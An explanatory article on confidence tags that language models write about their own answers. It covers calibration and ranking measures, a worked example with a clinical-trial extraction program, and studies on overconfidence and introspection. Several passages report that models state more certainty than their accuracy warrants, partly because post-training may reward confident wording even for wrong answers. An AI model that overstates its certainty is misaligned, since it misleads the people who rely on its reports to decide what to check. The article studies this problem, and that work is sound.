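# Self-reported confidence in language models, and output fields that can be checked instead

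## What a confidence tag claims and how to test it

A confidence tag is a number or label that a language model generates to indicate how certain its output is. It can be a percentage at the end of an answer, a phrase such as "confidence: high", or a data field with the value 0.95. The certainty expressed in a tag is called stated confidence, or "verbalized confidence" in research papers. Developers ask for tags because language models write their mistakes as fluently as their correct answers, and checking every output by hand can take nearly as much work as doing the task by hand. If a tag identified the doubtful outputs, people could check only those. Developers can measure whether a given tag does this, but the usual question, "is the tag reliable?", is too vague to measure because it can mean at least three things.

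### How a model generates an answer and its tag

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that has received "So long and thanks for". The model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" is 0.77. The program repeats this until the answer is complete, so every token depends on the prompt and the tokens already generated.

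The probability a model assigns to a piece of text as it generates it is the token probability. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens that follows a prompt *x*, the general formula is

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no larger than 1, so long answers score low regardless of quality. Researchers often correct for length by taking the *T*-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the *T* token probabilities (0.58 for "all the").

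Software can read token probabilities directly if the supplier exposes them. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts headlines into four categories, and it gave the label "Art" a probability of 97% for a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. OpenAI notes that this figure measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. Token probabilities also depend on wording and context. A model can split its probability between "12 weeks" and "three months" even when both are right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored identical answers in different contexts. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them.

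A model generates a confidence tag token by token, just as it generates the answer. When it writes "0.95" after an answer, the tokens that spell 0.95 have probabilities of their own, and nothing in the procedure makes the written number equal the probability of the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a tag can depend on the answer only if the tag comes after it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that no quantity in the generation process gives the probability that the answer as a whole is correct.

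### A program that reads trial reports

A program might read reports of clinical trials and write one record per trial, giving the drug, the dose, the number of participants, the main outcome, the result and, at the end, a confidence tag. Apart from the tag, such programs are common. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes one that needs no human intervention during extraction and was developed using 290 trials of a therapy for insomnia. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models fill in 48 fields for each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients.

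Such a program needs a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values an output must have. Its developers also need a golden set, a separate collection of items with trusted answers, to measure the program's error rate. Vivekanantha and colleagues made theirs by having two medical students extract the data independently and settle their differences. A surgery resident then verified the result.

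The program compares the tag with a threshold, accepts records at or above it, and sends the rest to a person. Developers set the threshold in different ways. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype with a default threshold of 0.7. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a system for financial documents that fits its threshold to documents with known answers, to keep the error rate among accepted fields within a limit the operator chooses. A default of 0.7 makes sense only if 0.7 means roughly what it appears to mean, but a fitted threshold depends much less on that.

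Systems also differ in what they do with outputs below the confidence threshold. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 21,041 trial reports against a standard checklist of what such reports should contain. For each item the model returned the criterion, a rationale, a decision and a confidence of Low, Medium or High. It tagged 90.8% of its 886,788 judgements High and none Low. The researchers analysed only the High judgements and dropped the rest without review. In the system that Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, a person looks at every draft, and the confidence gate decides only whether that person does a quick check or a full, field-by-field review. The gate uses token probabilities instead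 of a tag, and at a threshold of 0.99 it sends 52.8% of register index pages to the quick check.

### Sure of what?

Testing a confidence tag requires first deciding what the tag is about. *GeneReL* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 13,710 relationships between plant genes that language models extracted from papers. Of these, 90.2% are rated "high confidence", which Park and colleagues explain means that the source paper states the relationship firmly and the program parsed the statement properly. A biologist might take the rating to mean that the relationship is probably real, but a firmly stated claim can be false.

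For the trial program, a record counts as right if every value in it matches the report. The confidence tag doesn't indicate whether the trial itself was well run.

Requiring every value to be correct is a demanding standard. In the land-records system, 95.0% of register numbers and 90.9% of plot lists were correct, but only 86.8% of whole pages were. A tag on a whole record therefore refers to a less likely event than a tag on one field, and a developer who tests record tags against field accuracy, or the reverse, will get meaningless results. Answers can also be partly right. Vivekanantha and colleagues classed a correct mean with a missing range as "partially correct". The measures below need a yes or no, so someone has to decide beforehand whether such answers count as correct.

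### Calibration: does the number match accuracy?

A tag has good calibration if confidence and accuracy agree: of the records marked 80%, about 80% are right. In symbols, with *C* for the stated confidence and *Z* equal to 1 for a right record and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value *c* that the model uses. This is a property of a collection. A single record is right or wrong, and no single record can show that 0.80 was the correct thing to write.

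Suppose the trial program has processed 100 reports from the golden set, with these results (sampling error aside):

| Tag | Records | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap between tag and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 76 | 24 | 0.76 | |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size:

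$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of records, *B<sub>m</sub>* is one of *M* groups of records with similar tags, acc is the accuracy in that group, and conf is its average tag. For the 100 records, ECE is 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.12.

With only two tag values, each value forms its own group. Usually a researcher has to divide the confidence scale into bins, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that the result depends on where the bins are divided. ECE also doesn't show whether the error is overconfidence or underconfidence, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. For the trial program, that is 0.88 − 0.76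 = 0.12, the same as the ECE, because neither group is underconfident. If 18 of the 20 records tagged 0.60 had been right, that group would have been underconfident, and ECE would have risen to 0.18 while overconfidence fell to 0.06.

The Brier score works record by record and needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>* (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better:

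$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right record tagged 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident errors account for most of the total. The 80 records tagged 0.95 contribute 14.6 and the other 20 contribute 4.8, so the score is 19.4 / 100 = 0.194. A program that wrote 0.76 on every record would score 0.182, which is better than the model's tags by this measure.

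Alves and Vermeersch use a standard decomposition that shows where the trouble lies:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is the squared gap between tag and accuracy, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size. For the 100 records it is 0.80 × 0.15², or 0.018. Resolution is the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way: 0.80 × 0.04² + 0.20 × 0.16², or 0.0064. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.1824. Reliability error minus resolution plus uncertainty is again 0.194. Resolution is small because the groups' accuracies, 80% and 60%, are not very different from the 76% expected for a record with no tag.

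### Discrimination: does the tag rank right above wrong?

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its meaning is simpler than its name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. With ties counted as half a win,

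$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where *c*⁺ is the tag on a random right record and *c*⁻ the tag on a random wrong one.

The trial program has 76 right records and 24 wrong ones, which make 1,824 right-wrong pairs. The right record has the higher tag in 64 × 8 = 512 pairs and the lower tag in 12 × 16 = 192. The remaining 1,120 pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (512 + 560) / 1,824, or about 0.59. AUROC depends only on the order of the tags, so the same calculation works for labels like High and Medium. Computing an ECE for those labels would require inventing numbers for them first.

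A gate at 0.90 accepts 80 records, 16 of which are wrong. People review the other 20 and can catch 8 errors, so two thirds of all the errors enter the database without review. Twenty records picked at random would have contained 4.8 errors on average, so using the tag helps reviewers find about three more.

Suppose the developer corrects the overconfidence by replacing every 0.95 with 0.80. ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves to 0.176, but AUROC stays at 0.59 because the order of the records hasn't changed. A gate at 0.90 now accepts nothing, and a gate at 0.70 accepts the same 80 records as before, with the same 16 errors. The correction is useful because the developer now knows to expect errors in a fifth of the accepted records, but it doesn't help identify which records are wrong.

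A confidence tag can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and vice versa. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a constant tag equal to overall accuracy. If every trial record had a tag of 0.76, ECE would be zero and AUROC would be 0.5. In the opposite case, all 76 right records have a tag of 0.30 and all 24 wrong ones have a tag of 0.20. ECE is then very high, at 0.58, but a gate at 0.25 separates the right records from the wrong ones perfectly.

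Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Given some checked answers, a developer can fit a curve that maps stated numbers to observed accuracy. As Alves and Vermeersch note, a rescaling that preserves order can fix calibration but cannot improve the ranking. Their test shows that the 100 records are not an isolated case. A small model's stated scores had an ECE of only 0.07 but an AUROC of 0.57, and no threshold on those scores gave a set of accepted answers that was 90% accurate.

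Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. Munim and colleagues argue that confidence scores can be used to decide how much review a page needs only if they rank errors well. Which property matters more depends largely on the use. A doctor looking at one record has no other records to rank it against, so a tag of 0.95 needs to mean a 95% chance of being correct. A gate needs good ranking because it sorts many records, and its threshold can be fitted to data.

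Even for a gate, AUROC is an incomplete measure, because it averages over all thresholds while a strict gate depends only on the records with the highest scores. Alves and Vermeersch therefore also report coverage, the share of answers a gate can accept while those answers still meet a target accuracy. Four of the scores they tested, none of them stated by the model, had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at a 95% target ranged from 9% to 23%. For the trial program, coverage at a 90% target is zero, with or without the relabelling.

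### Does the tag report the model's internal state?

People who ask whether a tag is reliable sometimes want to know whether the model is truthfully reporting something about itself, as a person does who says "I'm not sure" and feels unsure, rather than about accuracy or ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that stated confidence mixes whether the model internally registers uncertainty with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

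A confidence tag can match the model's internal state exactly and still mislead. Suppose a trial report gives the comparison drug's dose in the abstract and the study drug's dose in the methods. The model copies the wrong dose, assigns it a token probability of 0.99, and writes "0.99" in the confidence field. The tag reports the token probability accurately even though the dose is wrong.

Confidence tags can also be well calibrated without containing any information about the model's internal state. The corrected tags in the worked example might come from a crude rule that assigns 0.60 to reports that are scanned images and 0.80 to all others. A clerk who had never used the model could apply that rule, and the tags would still have an ECE of zero on the golden set.

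A golden set therefore can't show by itself whether a tag is a self-report. Its right answers can be used to test calibration and discrimination, but testing for self-report means comparing tags with measurements from inside the model, or checking whether an outsider who sees the same input can predict the errors just as well. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants a working gate for today's documents, but it starts to matter when the documents change. A tag that follows scan quality will stop being useful once bad scans and bad records no longer go together. A tag that follows the model's internal state might remain useful, but only if that state also tracks the errors in the new documents.

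## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Most tests of stated confidence use questions with known answers. A researcher asks each question once, nobody disputes the reply, and a program compares the confidence tags with the answer key. Most real uses are less controlled. Even in these tests, results range from nearly perfect calibration to tags that are off by 60 percentage points on average. Much of that variation comes from the difficulty of the questions and the model being tested.

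### Early results, 2022 to 2023

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed that a language model can learn to write usable confidence tags. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each with the model's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of question, so if it got 30% of one type of subtraction question right, every answer of that type was labeled 30.

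Lin and colleagues then tested the trained GPT-3 on different arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its confidence tags had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant tag chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, the tags scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). So the skill carried over only partly to new questions. GPT-3 had to learn it, and they expected untrained models to lack it.

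Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported more general success in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their main results come from probabilities read directly from models with up to 52 billion parameters, not from tags, although people often cite the title as evidence that tags work. When a multiple-choice question listed lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. The researchers also showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and read the probability of "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, that probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, but with 20 examples it became reasonably accurate.

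In a third experiment, they trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. After training on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a passage-completion task. They also briefly tried training the model to write a percentage instead, but set that approach aside when early experiments showed no major gain.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the confidence that chat models state in writing, without any special training. Suppliers often hid token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. On trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for the estimated probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stated confidence also did better,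 but both were poor (0.350 and 0.445). Stated confidence did worse in some cases, such as Claude 1 on science questions. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each often helped, and for ChatGPT on science questions, four guesses instead of one cut the ECE from 0.234 to 0.065.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results on reasoning and professional questions. Across eight question sets, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63, while the older GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance. Most tags fell between 80% and 100%, usually at multiples of five. In one test, GPT-4 worked step by step through school mathematics problems, got 93.6% right, and tagged every answer 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064 because it was nearly always right, but the identical tags couldn't distinguish its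 wrong answers from its right ones.

GPT-4 appears in both 2023 studies, so the contrast between them probably owes more to the questions and prompts than to the model.

### Tags move less than accuracy does

To match accuracy, a model's stated confidence has to fall when the questions get harder. Michael and colleagues tested whether it does in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, using six question sets and a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

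That nine-point gap combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. All but one small model were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where accuracy was high. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

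Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and a minimum age and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability for any guess. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the real figure was 92.0%.

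A simple model shows how one habit can produce both errors. Suppose stated confidence follows accuracy, but too weakly:

$$\text{conf} = a + b \times \text{acc}, \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

Overconfidence is then

$$\text{conf} - \text{acc} = a - (1-b) \times \text{acc}$$

which is positive when accuracy is low and negative when it is high. Between the two LifeEval margins accuracy rose by 82.4 points and stated confidence by 46.3, so *b* is about 0.56. A line through the two points crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

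Michael and colleagues point out that any noisy signal of accuracy behaves the same way, so this doesn't require a tendency to boast. Average overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard the researcher's questions are, and a user can't correct a tag by subtracting nine points from it.

The average also covers very different models. Five of the eleven were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. On LifeEval, they had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A tag that didn't change with difficulty would score about 1 on this measure. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053.

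This is the best evidence that stated confidence can work well without special training by the user, but it has limits. The reasoning models were also newer and mostly larger than the chat models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The life tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers also kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form, so the result for the logic puzzles, the hardest ordinary question set, rests on 86 of the 230 puzzles.

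### Fifteen models on private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions. One researcher wrote them by hand, and the team kept them private because a central worry was contamination, meaning that models might have seen the questions in training. A quarter of the questions concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter need exact arithmetic, and a third quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 in a structured format, much like the confidence field in the trial program. Fifteen models, counting three reasoning settings of GPT-5 as separate models, answered each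 question three times.

The researchers compared each Brier score with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always writes 25%:

$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the fifteen models did worse than this. However, a random guesser is an odd baseline for a model that gets two thirds of the questions right. A tougher and more useful comparison is a constant confidence tag equal to the model's own accuracy *a*, which has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). The last column below gives this score for some of the models.

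| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
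| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Twelve of the fifteen models beat their own constant, most by a wide margin. They include Claude Opus 4.1, although it fell short of the 0.1875 baseline. One fixed number would have done about as well as 200 separate tags for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and much better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's tags were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

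ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for that particular claim is thin, since its Brier score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 are the same to three decimals and the runs varied by more than any difference between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make the general point better. Both got about 69% of the questions right, yet their Brier scores were 0.213 and 0.145.

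Comparing GPT-5's settings isolates the effect of reasoning better than the comparison in LifeEval, because the underlying model stays the same. The Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Going from low to standard effort seems to help, but the gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, and going from standard to high made no clear difference.

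On the unknowable questions, models typically stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, which the researchers count as underconfidence. But 25% is reasonable for a guess among four options, so the models may have scored higher because the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended. The human result also calls for caution because it comes from a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

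### Why tags run high

Stated confidence may not match accuracy because models imitate the human writing they learn to predict in pretraining. People tend to use round numbers when they state their certainty, and Xiong and colleagues note that high, round figures are also common in the text models learn from. A model asked for its confidence is therefore likely to answer "90%" whatever its real error rate. Lin and colleagues add that human confidence would fit a model badly because the questions that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for a model. GPT-3, for example, did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7.

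The roundness of the numbers supports this explanation. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval results, 91.4% of the chat models' tags and 61.1% of the reasoning models' tags were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. This is good evidence that models copy the form of human confidence statements, but much weaker evidence about why the numbers are too high. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a tag by at most 2.5 points, and the chat models were overconfident on LifeEval by almost 14 points. Showing that imitation sets the level would require changing the training text and checking whether the tags change with it, which none of these studies does.

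The other proposed cause is post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor (a "base model") into an assistant. In a common version, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The assistant then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If confident wording gets a higher score even when the answer is wrong, the assistant learns to sound confident. Regardless of wording, training toward the preferred answer can also put nearly all the probability on that answer and too little on the alternatives.

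The most direct evidence that post-training worsens calibration comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which compared six open models before and after post-training on the same general-knowledge questions. For probabilities read from the answer letters, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 in the base models and 0.19 after post-training. It rose to 0.22 with the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's. Accuracy improved by a few points at the same time.

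The calibration of stated percentages also worsened after post-training, and it was much worse to begin with. The researchers presented all four options one at a time and asked how likely each was to be correct. Average ECE was about 0.39 in the base models, 0.55 after post-training and 0.61 with the chat template. These values aren't comparable with those of other studies, because three of every four answers were wrong by design. But they do show that post-training can't be the only cause, because the base models hadn't been trained to please people and their stated percentages were already poorly calibrated. That fits the imitation account, or a lack of training on the task.

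The evidence that post-training harms calibration is strong, at least for these six models. The evidence about the mechanism is more indirect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave confident responses higher scores regardless of correctness, but their own experiment compares models only before and after all of post-training, so it can't show which part caused the harm.

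The damage may also be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, and that one adjustment largely repaired it on three different tests. They raised the "temperature", which flattens a set of probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With their value of *T* = 2.5 and two options, a probability of 95% becomes about 76%. If such a simple rescaling works, the training mostly made the probabilities too extreme and left much of the information in them intact. They warned that heavier training might do harm that rescaling can't undo.

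Post-training doesn't necessarily make tags worse. Lin and colleagues used additional training to improve them, and reasoning models did well on LifeEval despite extensive post-training. The effect presumably depends on what the training rewards.

### Who gave the answer?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. They placed identical answers either in the assistant's earlier turn or in the user's message, and asked models how likely each was to be correct. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. When the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. GPT-5.2, the one closed model they tested, showed differences of 11 and 22 points.

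Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the options were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn.

As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, then asking for a confidence value. In their tests this consistently reduced overconfidence, though by only about two points for percentages stated by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A developer could try it on the trial program by sending each finished record back in a new message. However, the remedy mainly lowers the numbers. Confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily whether the answer was presented as the model's or the user's, so developers might still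 be unable to identify the wrong records from the lower tags.

### Does the tag respond to the answer?

Kim and Kang re-examined Tian and colleagues' comparison of stated confidence and token probability by scoring identical answers in different contexts. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, for 20 combinations. They kept the answer, its stated confidence and its mark for correctness fixed, so only the token probability could change.

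Stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability after a bare question, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.57, but token probability ranked them better, at 0.76, after the prompt that had produced the answer. This change of prompt shifted the AUROC gap between the two methods by an average of 0.189, more than the average gap after the bare question (0.145). The ECE gap shifted by 0.287, compared with an original gap of 0.304. On each measure, the better method clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

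This doesn't directly overturn the 2023 result, because Tian and colleagues estimated probabilities by repeated sampling. But a claim that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability should specify the prompt used to measure token probability. Comparing confidence tags with an answer key is safer, since the entire shift came from the token probabilities, but the result still depends on how answers are scored. When Kim and Kang required answers to match the key exactly, measured accuracy fell by about 11 points, which increased the measured overconfidence of the same tags by the same amount.

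Their other experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on tags. They replaced the model's answer with one they had chosen and let the model write only the probability. Correct answers got just 5.6 points more than plausible wrong ones. The two got the same tag in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher tag in 22%. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the choice between two correct forms changed the tag by 11.4 points, twice the effect of being right. The tags fell to 18% on average when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. If the trial program's model behaved like these small ones, its tag might be low for a drug name in the dose field but probably not for the comparison drug's dose.

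In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method, using eleven models of up to 123 billion parameters. They first reworded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence barely changed, with a robustness score (1 minus the average standard deviation of the tags) of 0.98 or 0.99 on the two question sets described here.

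It is good that the tags were steady, but they also changed too little between answers with different meanings. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the tags differed between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases. That difference was 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. Small differences are partly reasonable, since two different wrong answers both deserve a low tag. But when the researchers asked the same models whether an answer was true and measured the probability of "True", the differences were 0.18 and 0.25, so the models were more sensitive to the answer than their written tags showed.

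Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show that ordinary tests can miss this problem. Each simulated question has a chance *c* of getting a right answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score that always equals *c* never looks at the answer, but it is perfectly calibrated by construction. It also ranks well. Right answers are more common at high *c* and wrong ones at low *c*, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

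This is higher than any AUROC given above for stated confidence. A tag can therefore do well in tests by tracking how difficult the question is. That would still be useful for the trial program, because difficult reports would go to a person. But the tag couldn't help choose between two candidate doses from the same report, and it would mark a careless error in an easy report as safe.

### Using a tag on a new task

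A developer adding a confidence field to the trial program can't rely on calibration figures from these studies. In Xia and colleagues' results, the same models, asked for confidence in the same way, had an average ECE of 0.15 on science questions and 0.61 on PopQA. The closest match to data extraction is Michael and colleagues' reading-comprehension set, where tags were a little too low. That set used multiple-choice questions about short passages, a very different task from finding the right number in a trial report. On a new task, a stated confidence of 0.95 is best read as a score whose relation to accuracy is unknown.

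The order of the tags is somewhat more reliable. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-4 in 2023, about 0.65 in Xia and colleagues' two question sets, and 0.70 for Kim and Kang's small models. At 0.65, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a stated confidence at least as high as that of a randomly chosen right one more than a third of the time. That is good enough to decide which records a person should read first, but a poor reason to leave the rest unread. The strongest models in ConfidenceBench probably rank answers better than this, but users have to check whether that holds for their own documents.

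The hard-easy effect suggests that if a developer tests the program on clean, recent reports and then runs it on scanned ones from the 1980s, accuracy will probably fall faster than the confidence stated in the tags. Tags that looked cautious in the test may then be overconfident, with no visible change in the output.

A developer can count how often each tag value occurs without needing an answer key. If 95% of records have the same value, the tag does little to sort them, however accurate that value is. Any further test needs a golden set and should use the exact prompt that the finished program will use. The developer also has to repeat the test after changing models, even when the change is an upgrade. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out after Gemini 2.5 Flash but had a worse Brier score in ConfidenceBench, 0.367 against 0.227.

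## Whether models have special access to their own certainty

Many people trust confidence tags before testing them because they reason that the model did the work, so it should be in the best position to report its own certainty. People trust each other's reports of uncertainty for the same reason. If a colleague extracts data from a trial report and says "I wasn't sure about the dose", the remark may reveal something that rereading the report would not.

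Spelled out for a language model, the argument has four premises:

1. While a model works on an answer, its internal state contains information about whether the answer is right.
2. Some of that information is available only to the model.
3. The model's confidence tag draws on it.
4. The information remains accurate on new material, even when the model is certain and wrong.

If all four hold, a tag provides evidence an outsider couldn't get by reading the same document. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on this special access mixed. The evidence that the information exists is much stronger than the evidence that tags use it.

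### What introspection requires

Introspection is the ability to know one's own mental states. Its hallmark is privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people know they feel without watching their own behaviour or looking for outside evidence. A language model would have privileged access if it had information about its own state that an outside observer could not get from the same input.

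Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense also needs second-order computation, in which the model forms a state that represents another of its states. For example, it might form an internal state with the content "my answer was a guess". They compare this with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its internal states, so the open question is whether it also forms descriptions of them.

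Accurate self-reports can't settle whether a model has special access to its own certainty. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, exceed a certain size. The rule's reports could be reliable and would depend on the model's own state, but the rule would work like any other detector. A model also uses its own activations when it labels a film review as positive, and that isn't usually called introspection.

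For a confidence tag, privileged access matters more than second-order computation. A crude rule that wrote a low number whenever some internal signal was weak could serve the trial program well. Second-order computation would matter for how widely the tag works, because a state that represents abnormal processing in general should respond to many kinds of abnormality, while the crude rule responds only to a weak signal.

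Researchers also disagree about how much a self-report must add to what an outsider could learn before it counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which an accurate report counts if the internal state it describes helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same effort or less.

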